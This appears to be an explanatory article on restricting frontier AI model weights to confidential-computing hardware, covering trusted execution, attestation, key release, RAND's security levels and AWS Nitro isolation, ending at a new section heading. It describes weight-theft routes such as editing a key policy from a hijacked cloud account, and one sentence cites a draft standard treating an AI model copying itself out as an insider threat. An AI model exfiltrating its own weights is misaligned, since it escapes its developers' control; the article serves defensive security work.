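# Restricting frontier model weights to confidential-computing hardware in mixed accelerator fleets

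## Weights in use, trusted execution and attestation

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The weights of a frontier model, one at or near the limit of current capabilities, take up terabytes of storage. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions or monitoring. A thief also avoids the cost of training, which is nearly all of the expense. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study of such theft by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimated cost of half a cent or less to run such a model on a thousand tokens (fragments of words).

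Confidential computing is a family of hardware features that protect data while a machine processes it. A lab can use these features to set a rule that software may decrypt the most sensitive weights only on machines that isolate the weights and first prove their own state. Restricted weights are the weights under such a rule and any copies derived from them.

Restricting weights to confidential-computing hardware is easier with one kind of chip than with several, and the large labs now use several. Anthropic runs its models on NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, in three companies' clouds, according to the blogger elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. OpenAI announced deals with AMD and Broadcom in October 2025 to supplement its NVIDIA fleet. These accelerators, chips built for the heavy computation of AI, differ in what they protect and what they can prove.

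### Why a running model exposes its weights

Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use by a processor. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes the technology, starts from this division. Ordinary encryption protects data in the first two states. A thief who copies an encrypted file from a storage bucket, or intercepts it between data centres, cannot use it without the key.

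That protection ends when the model starts to run. Inference, the computation that turns a user's prompt into an answer, consists largely of multiplying inputs by weights, and the circuits that do the multiplying need the unencrypted values. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, could conceivably avoid this, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI lab Anthropic, judged it too immature for the scale and speed that inference demands. The weights therefore stay decrypted in memory for as long as the model serves users, which may be around the clock for a commercial product. Training also exposes the weights, because the machine holds and updates them in memory.

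On an ordinary server, quite a few parties could read that memory:

- The host operating system manages every program on the machine and can look into the memory of each.
- The hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server among several virtual machines, can read the memory of all of them.
- Administrators, whether they work for the lab or for the cloud company, can use management tools, debuggers and memory dumps.
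- Someone with physical access can tap the wiring between processor and memory, or attempt a cold boot attack, which recovers data that lingers in memory chips after a restart.

An intruder who takes over one of the software layers or an administrator's account gets the same view. Elsiejang1 argues that attackers began targeting data in use because encryption at rest and in transit had become standard.

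### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the machine's administrators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties of a TEE: even the operating system's kernel cannot access its memory, debugging functions such as breakpoints and traces do not work inside it, and it can produce a signed proof of the code it is running. Hardware has to enforce the isolation because software cannot reliably guard against other software with the same privileges. For example, if one kernel module isolates a program, another can switch the isolation off.

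The hardware can block read requests from outside the TEE, and it can also encrypt the memory. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short guide page, describes an engine that encrypts data before it enters memory and decrypts it only when needed for computation. Either method prevents a hypervisor from reading the data. Blocking requests does not protect against a probe on the memory chips, because the probe doesn't make requests.

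The same RAND page overstates the security of hardware enclaves (another name for TEEs) by repeating a vendor's claim that they are tamper-proof against physical access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical attacks, including cold boot, as a risk that comes with the technology. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a cross-industry task force, notes that the threat models of commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks altogether.

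A TEE can enclose a single process, a container (a packaged application) or a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential virtual machine. The host can start it, stop it or deny it resources, but cannot read its memory. AMD and Intel both offer the feature on server processors. Existing software can run in a confidential virtual machine with few changes, but the guest operating system and all its services run inside it too, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for the protection to hold. A confidential virtual machine removes the host's software from that base but leaves much of the customer's own software in it.

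In an AI server, the host processor mostly coordinates, while the accelerators do the arithmetic and keep the weights in their own memory. A TEE on the host processor alone would stop the hypervisor from reading the host's memory but leave the weights on the accelerators exposed. The link between the host and the accelerators would also be exposed, and the accelerators have their own debugging functions, which could give access to the weights.

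Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the boundary to accelerators. With native protection, the accelerator itself provides isolation, encryption and attestation. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them into private memory. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer this, in July 2023. A bridged accelerator has no such features, or its owner does not use them. Instead, the host's TEE is extended to include the accelerator, and hardware rules can block everything else on the machine from accessing it. The weights then cross the link unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that the approach "is not airtight". Their white paper also leaves out the fast connections between accelerators, a sizeable omission because frontier models' weights are usually spread over many chips.

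### How attestation works

A lab that sends weights to a distant data centre cannot see whether the TEE there is real. In attestation, the hardware signs a statement of what it is and what software it loaded, which a remote party can verify. (Writers on AI governance also use the word in a different sense, for assurances about a model's fairness or robustness.) The IETF, which sets internet standards, defines three roles in its *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and a relying party decides whether to trust the attester. For restricted weights, the relying party is whatever system controls the decryption key.

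The process runs in four steps.

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, it computes a hash of the low-level boot software, then of the operating system, then of the program that will handle the weights. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file; changing one bit of the file gives a different fingerprint. The hardware records these measurements in registers that later software cannot simply overwrite.
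2. **Signature.** The hardware signs the measurements with a private key. In many designs the manufacturer put that key into the chip, and a certificate links it to the manufacturer, so the signature also shows that the chip is genuine.
3. **Comparison.** The verifier checks the signature, and whether the manufacturer has since revoked the certificate. It then compares the measurements with reference values, the known-good measurements for each component. Chip makers supply the values for their own firmware. The lab computes the values for its own program when it builds it.
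4. **Decision.** The relying party applies its policy. It might refuse a machine in debug mode, or one with outdated firmware. If the machine passes, the relying party can release the key that decrypts the weights.

A successful attestation establishes that a particular kind of chip loaded particular software, but not that the software is correct. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri et al., 2026) includes this condition when it defines a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that a "(correctly constructed)" program does what it is told. If the approved program has a bug in the code that reads users' prompts, an attacker could send a malformed prompt, gain control inside the TEE and read the weights. The measurements would still match the reference values because they were taken at start-up.

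A matching hash does not show that the program corresponds to the source code that the lab's reviewers read. If an attacker has compromised the build system, the lab may unknowingly compute and approve a reference value for malicious code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend reproducible builds as one answer, in which several parties independently compile the same source and check that they get identical files. They also warn about debug mode, in which the signature is authentic but outsiders can watch the program run, so the policy has to reject it explicitly. A stolen signing key is worse, because its holder can forge attestation statements for machines with no protection. Reference values also don't protect against a flaw that someone planted at the chip maker.

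Confidential computing therefore requires trusting the manufacturer, and outsiders have trouble checking whether that trust is deserved. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found that users can turn on NVIDIA's version without changing their applications. They also found that the system is proprietary and highly complex, and they had to reconstruct its architecture before they could assess it.

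ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, is cautious for related reasons. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* concludes that the technology cannot secure an entire system on its own, that customers must still harden their software against attacks from the host, and that mature software for tying attestation to the delivery of secrets is lacking. Promoters of the technology do not really dispute the first point. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), whose lead editor is an NVIDIA engineer, presents it as a set of capabilities whose benefits grow as customers integrate them more deeply. A lab that only switches the feature on should therefore expect rather little benefit.

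### Four attackers and five security levels

How well a TEE protects model weights depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and hardware isolation helps against only some of them. Most attackers fall into four groups.

A **remote intruder** breaks in over the network and takes control of the host. A sound TEE stops the intruder from reading the weights out of memory, but the intruder can still attack the program inside the TEE or look for a copy elsewhere. RAND stresses that a less secure extra copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive system.

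A **lab insider** starts with legitimate access. A TEE stops an employee from dumping the memory of an inference server, but it may not stop them from changing the program the lab approves or the policy that governs the keys. The protection depends largely on whether one person can make such a change alone.

A **compute-provider insider** works for the company that owns or operates the machines, and may control the hypervisor or have physical access to the rack. Confidential computing addresses this threat most directly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who already controls everything outside the TEE.

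A **state with physical access** can open servers, attach instruments to them, or tamper with components before delivery. Thiergart and colleagues point out that data must be unencrypted inside the compute cores during calculation, which makes the cores a target. They also count an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a distinct form of insider threat, though their draft contains no measures specific to it.

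RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, ranks systems by the strongest operation they should withstand.

| Level | What the system should thwart | Examples of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal hacker groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
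| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system includes every measure from SL1 to SL3. SL3 is the first level to cover insiders, and SL4 is the first to cover states. RAND doesn't assign a separate level to the compute provider's staff. A technician with a grudge seems to belong at SL3, and one recruited by a foreign intelligence service at SL4 or SL5.

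SL5, the highest level, is far harder to reach than the others. Thiergart and colleagues describe an SL5 attacker as comparable to an operation of 1,000 experts with years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible", and the task force behind the draft standard hopes to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029.

RAND offers these security levels as rough benchmarks, not as a compliance standard. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, although RAND described it in mid-2024 as not yet ready for production. The scale also does not specify which models need which level. RAND's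 *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which later adapted the framework to research ideas, calls it conditional because it sets out the protection needed against a given attacker but leaves others to decide which attacker to plan for.

There are three broad views on how far to rely on attested hardware. The strictest is that restricted weights should be allowed only on natively protected accelerators because, as elsiejang1 puts it, weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. A more permissive view is that other chips are acceptable too if the cloud has platform isolation, a host design that denies the provider's own operators access to customers' machines. The third is that other defences should come first, such as the air-gapped sites and government powers that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) considers indispensable for SL5, or the physical caps on outgoing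 data that Thiergart and colleagues propose in case everything else fails.

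## The case for releasing sensitive weights only to attested accelerators

On the strictest view, restricted weights should run only on natively protected accelerators that have attested their state. The key management service (KMS), which holds the decryption keys, should refuse to release them to any other machine. The first reason is that a thief who copies the weights from a single server has the whole model, and the lab cannot take it back.

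An attacker may need to copy only part of a model. RAND advises labs to assume that four bits of each weight would be enough for a model that performs decently. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only some of its parts, RAND thinks a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

An attacker who needs only one readable copy of the weights can target the one with the worst protection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lab runs a model at five sites. Four have a 1% annual chance of theft each, and the fifth has a 10% chance. If the sites fail independently, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.90, or about 13.5%. Halving the risk at all four safer sites lowers this only to 11.8%, while cutting the fifth site's risk to 1% lowers it to 4.9%.

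The same arithmetic favors fewer sites, since five well-secured sites are still nearly five times as risky as one. RAND's measures for SL3 include keeping the weights in a small number of centrally managed places, where researchers cannot simply make another copy. Its examples of neglected copies come from outside AI. Attackers exploited a less secure environment where Uber kept backups of user data, and a thief stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had personal data on 17.5 million people.

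Requiring attestation also makes the hardware rule easier to enforce. A written rule works only if everyone who sets up a server knows it and follows it, across several clouds and often in a hurry to add capacity. If the KMS releases the key only after a successful attestation, an unapproved machine cannot decrypt the weights. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that labs enforce security policies through code whenever feasible, because instructions to staff are less reliable.

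OpenAI made a version of this case in a May 2024 blog post on secure infrastructure for advanced AI. It proposed giving GPUs their own cryptographic identities, so that a lab could encrypt weights that only particular GPUs could decrypt. The post called for research and investment when GPUs had only recently gained such features, and it is poor evidence of what OpenAI does now.

### Which attackers a weaker site helps

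The weakest-site argument assumes an attacker who can reach every site and picks the easiest. That describes some attackers better than others.

An intruder who breaks in over the network can probe all of a lab's sites and concentrate on the one where control of the host is enough to read the weights. That control should not be enough on natively protected hardware. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a page of its product documentation, people with privileged access to the host, the hypervisor or the data centre shouldn't be able to see weights, keys or decrypted memory through normal platform control. The same page excludes vulnerable inference code inside the confidential virtual machine. A lab probably runs much the same inference code at all its sites, so an intruder who finds a flaw in it can also attack the sites with protected hardware.

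A compute-provider insider can usually reach only their own company's machines. Adding a weaker provider therefore exposes the weights to that provider's staff but leaves the risk from other providers' staff about the same. For staff who do have access, the type of chip matters a great deal, because native protection can stop an administrator who could otherwise copy the weights with just a memory dump.

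A lab insider who administers attestation or key release can obtain the weights even if every accelerator in the fleet has native protection. NVIDIA lists a compromised administrator of this kind among the threats that its technology does not address. A site with weaker protection mainly helps the larger number of employees who can log in to servers but do not control the keys.

The choice of chip matters less against a state with physical access, because NVIDIA's threat model also excludes physical attacks. Guards, location and staff reliability may matter more. A lightly guarded building could well be the weakest site in the fleet even if its accelerators are attested.

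The argument is therefore strongest against intruders who have taken over a host and against the compute provider's own staff. Both threats are serious, and a lab that rents most of its machines faces them every day.

### RAND's three conditions for SL4

RAND's 2024 report includes confidential computing among the measures for SL4, "when available". Buying chips with the feature is not enough. Because labs can use the technology for several purposes, RAND set three conditions for using it to protect weights:

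1. The TEE protects against physical attacks. RAND noted that the GPU implementations of the time did not.
2. A key generated inside the TEE encrypts the weights, and only the TEE stores that key.
3. The TEE runs only signed code that the lab has specified and audited in advance. The code decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs the model's response. It cannot output the weights, the key or anything else.

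A lab could restrict its weights to natively protected accelerators and still fail all three conditions. The first depends on the chip maker, and NVIDIA's accelerators do not meet it on their own because NVIDIA excludes physical attacks from its threat model. The other two depend on how the lab manages its keys and software.

RAND does not treat confidential computing as sufficient for SL4. An SL4 system also needs four independent security layers, each of which should hold if all the others fail, and must keep the weights in physically separate setups with hardware limits on their output. RAND suspected that a standard cloud service could not provide this, although a "more boutique service" might. A lab that spreads its weights across three ordinary clouds would have trouble meeting SL4 whatever chips it used.

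For SL5, RAND's report describes a device that does not yet exist. It resembles a hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which banks and certificate authorities keep their most important keys, but it would keep the whole model inside, not just its key. Its hardware would restrict use to inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND expected all production use of an SL5 model to take place on such devices, but acknowledged unanswered questions, including how to synchronise weights between GPUs during training.

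RAND's report on algorithmic insights, which followed its 2024 report, describes weights as something a lab can centralise and secure, whereas ideas spread through documents, conversations and people's heads. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led the 2024 report, proposes a national effort to reach the top level. Nevo now also warns that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If that is right, measures that would have stopped a criminal group in 2024 may not stop a similar group later, and labs may need the SL4 measures sooner than they planned.

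The draft SL5 standard asks more of the accelerator than RAND did. In its part on *security architecture*, it calls for chips that:

- hold their own identity and keys, and can attest to their own state;
- deny the host access to their memory, whatever software the host runs;
- encrypt the traffic between accelerators;
- resist tampering with the cores and memory where data is unencrypted;
- check that only authorised code runs.

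One of the draft's open questions is whether accelerators that meet these requirements will be available in time. However, the task force's more than 50 participants include chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

The term "attested accelerator" has no settled definition. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied TEE designs for GPUs and other accelerators and found no standard criterion for building one. NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a report from the US standards agency on confidential computing in the cloud, was still a draft open for comment in May 2026. A lab that writes a strict rule therefore has to specify the properties it requires, because "supports confidential computing" could cover chips with very different protection.

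### How the key reaches the weights

In June 2025 Anthropic and Pattern Labs, since renamed Irregular, published a design for releasing weights after attestation. Irregular presents the paper as going beyond the brief directions in RAND's report, and notes that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote that report. Because of this connection, the two documents' agreement on the value of confidential computing should not count as two independent opinions.

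The design relies on envelope encryption, which uses two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays in the KMS, encrypts the data key. The lab can store this "wrapped" data key next to the encrypted weights. The KMS handles only the small data key, so terabytes of weights never have to pass through it. Access to the model then depends less on knowing a secret than on having permission under the KMS's policy.

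The release of a key then goes as follows.

1. **Encrypting the weights.** The lab encrypts the finished model with the data key, has the KMS wrap that key, and puts the results in cloud storage.
2. **Starting the enclave.** Software on the host starts the TEE and loads the inference program into it. The program can communicate with the outside world only through one predefined channel, which runs through the host.
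3. **Sending the attestation.** The program generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. It opens an encrypted connection to the KMS and sends the wrapped data key with an attestation document. The document contains the new public key, and the hardware's signature covers it.
4. **Checking it.** The KMS verifies the signature and compares the measurements with those that its policy allows.
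5. **Returning the key.** The KMS unwraps the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The program recovers the data key with its private key and decrypts the weights.

The exchange uses a fresh public key because the host carries all the messages and the design assumes that an attacker controls the host. An attacker who records the exchange or replays an old attestation document still can't read the reply, because the matching private key never leaves the enclave. Substituting a different public key would invalidate the hardware's signature. These protections depend on the KMS checking the signature correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if it doesn't, an attacker could replace the enclave with a malicious one and still pass attestation.

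Encryption lets the lab keep the stored weights under lighter security than the running model. However, a thief can still steal the encrypted file and keep it until there is a way to decrypt it, such as a later compromise of the KMS or a quantum computer that breaks the encryption. Envelope encryption also means that the secret to protect is a small key instead of a very large set of weights. RAND gives an example of a server whose output is limited to 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to exfiltrate, while a typical 256-bit key would take less than a second. RAND makes a similar point about side channels, which are unintended signals such as changes in a chip's power use. Many experts think a whole model is too large to leak that way, but an attacker could use a side channel to steal the key.

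#### One TEE or two

The enclave in these steps can be a single TEE on the accelerator or two linked TEEs, one on the host's processor and one on the accelerator. With a single TEE, the accelerator attests to its own state and obtains the key itself. The host doesn't need a TEE because it only forwards encrypted data that it cannot read. With two TEEs, the host's TEE decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator's TEE, which decrypts them for use. The weights are then readable in both TEEs, so a flaw in either could expose them.

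A single TEE suits the strict view better because less can go wrong, but some hardware needs more than one. The draft SL5 standard notes that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE in the host's processor to isolate memory and verify code. A rule that approves Blackwell must therefore also specify the host processor. Bridged accelerators have no TEE of their own, so they fit neither arrangement.

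Anthropic could not apply the strict rule across its own fleet when it co-wrote the design. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), its post accompanying the white paper, Anthropic said that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. It was exploring the use of a small trusted program on a separate virtual machine, and would meanwhile rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the data centre. It described this as early research and said it was too soon to predict the results. It also urged chip designers to build confidential computing into their accelerators, which would reduce the other hardware and software that the lab has to trust.

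### Where the key service runs

Anthropic's post says that the decision whether to trust an environment "ultimately rests on the keyserver". If someone can make the keyserver release the key to an unapproved machine, it does not matter how secure the approved machines are. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the keyserver.

| Place | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
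| The cloud company's own KMS, in the lab's account | Convenient, and may already support rules for enclaves | A compromised administrator account, or a compromised cloud company, can get at the weights |
| A KMS on a machine that the lab owns, possibly in another cloud | An attacker cannot rewrite its policy from the cloud account | The lab has to build it securely, check attestations correctly and protect traffic over an outside network |
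| A KMS inside the enclave that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE | Hard to build, and some enclaves have no lasting storage |

In their example of the first arrangement failing, an attacker takes over the lab's administrator account on AWS, Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, identifies the key that protects them, and edits the key's policy to add permission for themselves. The KMS then grants the attacker's decryption request because the edited policy allows it, and the attacker obtains the model without attacking an accelerator or forging an attestation.

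Taking over such an account need not involve much hacking. RAND asked experts how likely it was that a single operation could bribe or persuade an insider in a way that brought the attacker closer to the weights. Their rough estimates were 60 to 80% for the most capable criminal groups and above 80% for top state operations. Those figures assume an average technology company with only basic security, so a frontier lab should do better. Even so, they are a reason to worry about any arrangement that lets one person edit the policy.

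If the lab runs its own key management service (KMS), the cloud administrator can't change the decryption policy, but somebody at the lab still has to maintain the service. The white paper says this option eliminates the risk of policy edits. That seems too strong, because the paper also acknowledges that anyone with permission to change a decryption policy can technically decrypt the weights, which would include the people who run the lab's service.

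A lab that uses several clouds could rely on each provider's key management service (KMS), but it would then have several policies and sets of administrators, and a weakness in any one of them could expose the model. A single KMS under the lab's control would avoid this, but it would have to verify every kind of attestation in the fleet. The white paper describes verifying even one kind as a challenging engineering task with potential pitfalls.

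Under RAND's second condition, the key should be "generated within the TEE and stored only within the TEE". Pattern Labs and Anthropic read this as effectively requiring the third option for SL4 and SL5. On this reading, the five steps above fall short of SL4 when the KMS is outside the enclave, even if everything works as intended. A looser reading might allow a separate TEE that only holds keys, but RAND's wording does not obviously permit it.

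Putting the KMS inside the enclave risks losing the key. Some enclaves based on virtual machines have no permanent storage, and they may lack a confidential source of random numbers from which to regenerate the same key. A lab can work around this by keeping one enclave running at all times with the key in its encrypted memory, but the key is lost if that enclave stops. RAND accepts such losses at SL5 and calls for an irrecoverable key policy, with no alternative way to retrieve a lost key. To be able to recover its model, a lab would need another readable copy, which could also be stolen.

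This is harder at scale because a commercial model runs on many machines, each of which has to decrypt the weights. Either every enclave has its own key and its own encrypted copy, or the enclaves pass a key among themselves after checking one another's attestations. The white paper does not establish which would be better, so the version of the rule that meets SL4 is still less developed than the version with an external KMS.

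### The program that handles the weights

Once the key arrives, the program in the enclave can read the whole model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this program a loader and invoker because it loads the weights and runs them. If it leaks the weights, through malice or by mistake, the rest of the scheme fails to protect them, even though the hardware is genuine, the measurements match, and the KMS released the key in line with its policy. The enclave might also make the theft harder to notice because it shuts out monitoring tools, which could leave unusual network traffic as the lab's only clue.

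Some leaks are easy to miss in a review. RAND points out that a function that returns a single weight looks harmless, but an attacker can call it repeatedly to collect all the weights. An engineer who can run the model with a custom loss function (the formula that scores its errors in training) can also extract the weights. Reviewers therefore have to consider what the program would reveal over many requests as well as in one.

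The white paper recommends keeping the program small and generic. It should work with many models so that it rarely has to change, and it should contain no secrets, because the program file is not encrypted and anyone who obtains it can reverse-engineer it. The paper also advises developers to start from an empty container image and add only the libraries they need. Anthropic's post similarly proposes keeping most of the inference software outside the trusted part, where engineers could change it often without putting the weights at risk.

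The code that runs on the accelerator has to be trusted with the weights, since it does the arithmetic on them. In Anthropic's sketch, the loader accepts this code only if a secure build server has signed it, after checking that several engineers have reviewed it. That may be a lot of code to review. RAND doubted that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they depend on so much other software, and thought that securing or replacing them would take a very significant effort. A lab with three kinds of accelerator would presumably have to do much of this work three times, because each kind needs its own low-level software.

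The hardware measures the compiled program, not the source code that reviewers read. The lab therefore needs reproducible builds, so that other parties can compile the same source and check that the result matches the published program.

Reproducing an enclave build is harder than it may sound, because every stage must produce the same output each time. There are usually three stages: a compiler turns the source into a program, a second tool puts the program into a container image, and a third packages the image for the enclave and computes its measurements. Even a recorded date can make two untampered builds of the same source differ. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention Bazel as a build tool that can produce reproducible builds for Confidential Space, Google's service for running containers in a TEE. Where a reproducible build is not possible, they suggest using analysis tools to compare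 the program with its source, or adopting a program that an independent party has built and vouched for.

Matching files do not rule out a fault that all the builders share, such as a tampered compiler that gives everyone the same tampered program. The white paper gives an example from a 2016 security conference, where researchers showed that build tools for Intel's enclaves came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have altered them in transit. A lab that relies on reproducible builds therefore has to check its tools as well as its own code.

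### Training, research and other copies

The white paper covers only inference, leaving out training, fine-tuning and interpretability research, which examines a model's internal workings. It also warns that an insecure backup could defeat the arrangement. For the strict view this is a large gap. If a thief needs only one readable copy to steal the model, a rule that covers only the machines serving customers doesn't protect enough of the copies. RAND, by comparison, considers five environments: training, research, internal use, public access through an interface, and installations run by another organisation.

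The design normally starts with a trained model whose weights already exist unencrypted on the machines that trained it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest two ways of dealing with this. The lab can harden those machines, encrypt the weights and then destroy the unencrypted copy, though a thief could still steal that copy before it is destroyed. Or the lab can train the model inside a TEE, so that even the lab never has direct access to the weights. They think training in a TEE might suit models that need SL4 or SL5, but they do not say how to build such a system.

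Research may be the hardest case, because researchers often need to look at the weights or run new code on them. RAND found that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, give full access to the weights and so fit none of the restricted interfaces it recommends. One of its alternatives is a room with an isolated network, where engineers can run any code but cannot bring in or take out electronic devices. Such a room doesn't require attested accelerators. The draft SL5 standard leaves open whether verifying what an accelerator runs is feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability work. Until it is, a lab that allows no exceptions to the rule may have to stop some of its research on the restricted model.

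## The case for relying on the cloud platform's isolation across mixed chips

Requiring chips with confidential computing can put much of a lab's fleet off limits to its best models. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab rents 100,000 accelerators and only 40,000 have this protection built in. A restricted model could run only on those 40,000, even if thousands of others stood idle. Supporters of platform isolation would let the lab use all 100,000 if the cloud company has built its servers to keep its own operators out. They argue that the kind of chip matters much less if nobody at the provider can read a rented machine's memory. The lab could also apply one standard to GPUs and custom chips, without revising a list of approved chips for every new generation.

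AWS makes this argument and has a commercial interest in it, since it rents out both GPUs and its own Trainium and Inferentia chips. AWSInsider's *How Nitro System Became the Key to AWS' AI Security Efforts* quotes a 2024 company post in which AWS claims that no Amazon employee can access data that customers send to an accelerator. The claim covers instances (AWS's word for rented virtual machines) with either Amazon's chips or GPUs. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), a set of slides by an AWS vice president, extends it to "hardware platforms and AI accelerators" in general. Anthropic's 2025 plan to rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor was close to this view, though Anthropic presented it as a stopgap.

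AWS can make commitments only about its own cloud. A lab that also runs models on TPUs in Google's data centres would need a similar commitment from Google, backed by similar evidence, so in practice a single standard would probably become a separate one for each provider.

### How the Nitro System keeps operators out

On a typical commercial server, an administrator of the hypervisor has full access to the system. AWS redesigned its servers to remove that access, and launched the result, the Nitro System, in 2017. It underlies every instance type that AWS has launched since the start of 2018. AWS (2024) describes three main components:

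- The **Nitro Cards** are separate devices of AWS's own design that control the server and handle its networking and storage.
- The **Nitro Hypervisor** is a deliberately minimal program that divides memory and processors among customers. According to Wilson, it has no shell and no remote login, so an operator has nowhere to type commands.
- The **Nitro Security Chip** is the hardware root of trust, the component on which all the checks at start-up depend. It also protects the server's firmware from unauthorised changes.

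The Nitro cards have their own processors and memory but, according to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, they typically share an enclosure and power supply with the main board.

Operators still maintain the servers by sending commands through a limited set of administrative interfaces. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that Nitro components never open an outgoing connection in normal operation. They wait for a command, carry it out and return the result. AWS claims that none of the administrative commands gives access to customer data, and that even its most privileged staff cannot get around this. Because of this design, AWS engineers cannot debug a faulty production server in place, and for some rare faults they have to work with the customer to reproduce the problem on separate test hardware.

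AWS also encrypts the main memory of instances with recent processors, but this alone does not protect an accelerator's memory, where the weights are stored most of the time.

### The contract and the outside review

AWS has promised in its service terms since 2023 that its staff have no technical means to read or copy customers' content on Nitro instances (AWS, 2023). If the promise turns out to be false, a lab has grounds for a legal claim, but a court cannot retrieve stolen weights. The standard terms also require customers to waive any right of physical access to AWS's servers, so a lab on those terms cannot send its own inspectors.

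AWS has, however, paid for an outside review. Redford and Kuan, two consultants at the British security company NCC Group, examined the design in late 2022 and early 2023. Their report, published in Spanish as *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (2023), tested seven claims about the design. These include claims that no employee can log in to a host, that no administrative command can reach customer content, that AWS logs every use of those commands, and that hosts run only signed software, which no employee can install directly. The consultants concluded that the design fully supported all seven.

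They also described safeguards that AWS's shorter summaries leave out. To send a command, an operator needs a short-lived digital token that works only for particular machines. Quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect. There is no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections, which matters because such procedures are an obvious target for an insider.

The review's method limits how far readers can rely on these findings. Redford and Kuan interviewed AWS engineers and read documents that AWS supplied. They did no hands-on testing, and their scope excluded the hypervisor's code, the firmware, the Nitro Cards and physical security. They say they cannot confirm that the system AWS built matches the design they reviewed.

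Later accounts tend to drop this qualification. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, quotes the words "as a matter of design", but Wilson's slides state only that the review affirmed all of AWS's security claims. Pattern Labs and Anthropic even cite the review as third-party verification of how AWS implemented its access controls, which the reviewers said they could not provide. The review is good evidence that AWS designed the system with care, but weak evidence on whether an AWS insider could read weights from an accelerator today, because it is more than three years old and none of the seven claims mentions accelerators.

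### Attesting an ordinary instance

A lab also has to know that the software it runs on the instance is the software it approved. Until 2025, AWS's main tool for checking this was Nitro Enclaves, which splits off a small isolated virtual machine from an instance. An enclave has processors, memory and a single channel to its parent instance, but it cannot use a GPU. AWS said in 2024 that enclaves let customers keep model weights out of reach of their own staff, but that could not have applied to a frontier model running on accelerators.

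AWS filled this gap in 2025 with attestation for ordinary instances, which can use accelerators. Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a machine-made transcript of a talk by AWS engineer Alex Graf, explains the method. The lab builds a machine image that packs the operating system's kernel, early start-up files and start-up settings into one file. Those settings contain a hash of the rest of the file system. When the instance starts, its firmware hashes the whole file and stores the result in a register of NitroTPM, a virtual security chip that AWS provides. Changing anything in the image would therefore change the stored hash.

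NitroTPM then issues an attestation document that contains the measurements and is signed with a key only Nitro machines can use. The KMS can check this document before it releases the key to the weights. According to Graf, the document proves that the instance is running the lab's image on a Nitro host, where AWS's operators have no access.

The proof about the image is the stronger of these because the lab can compute the expected measurement itself. The lab still has to make the image secure. AWS's sample images don't let operators log in, but if a lab adds a way to log in and approves the new measurement, attestation will succeed and the lab's staff may be able to copy the weights.

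The proof about the host rests on a signature from AWS. According to Graf, the attestation document does not include measurements of the hypervisor or the Nitro Cards that the lab could compare with its own reference values. The accelerator does not sign anything either. The lab learns that the machine belongs to the Nitro family, but must trust AWS about what that implies.

### Two ways to bridge an accelerator

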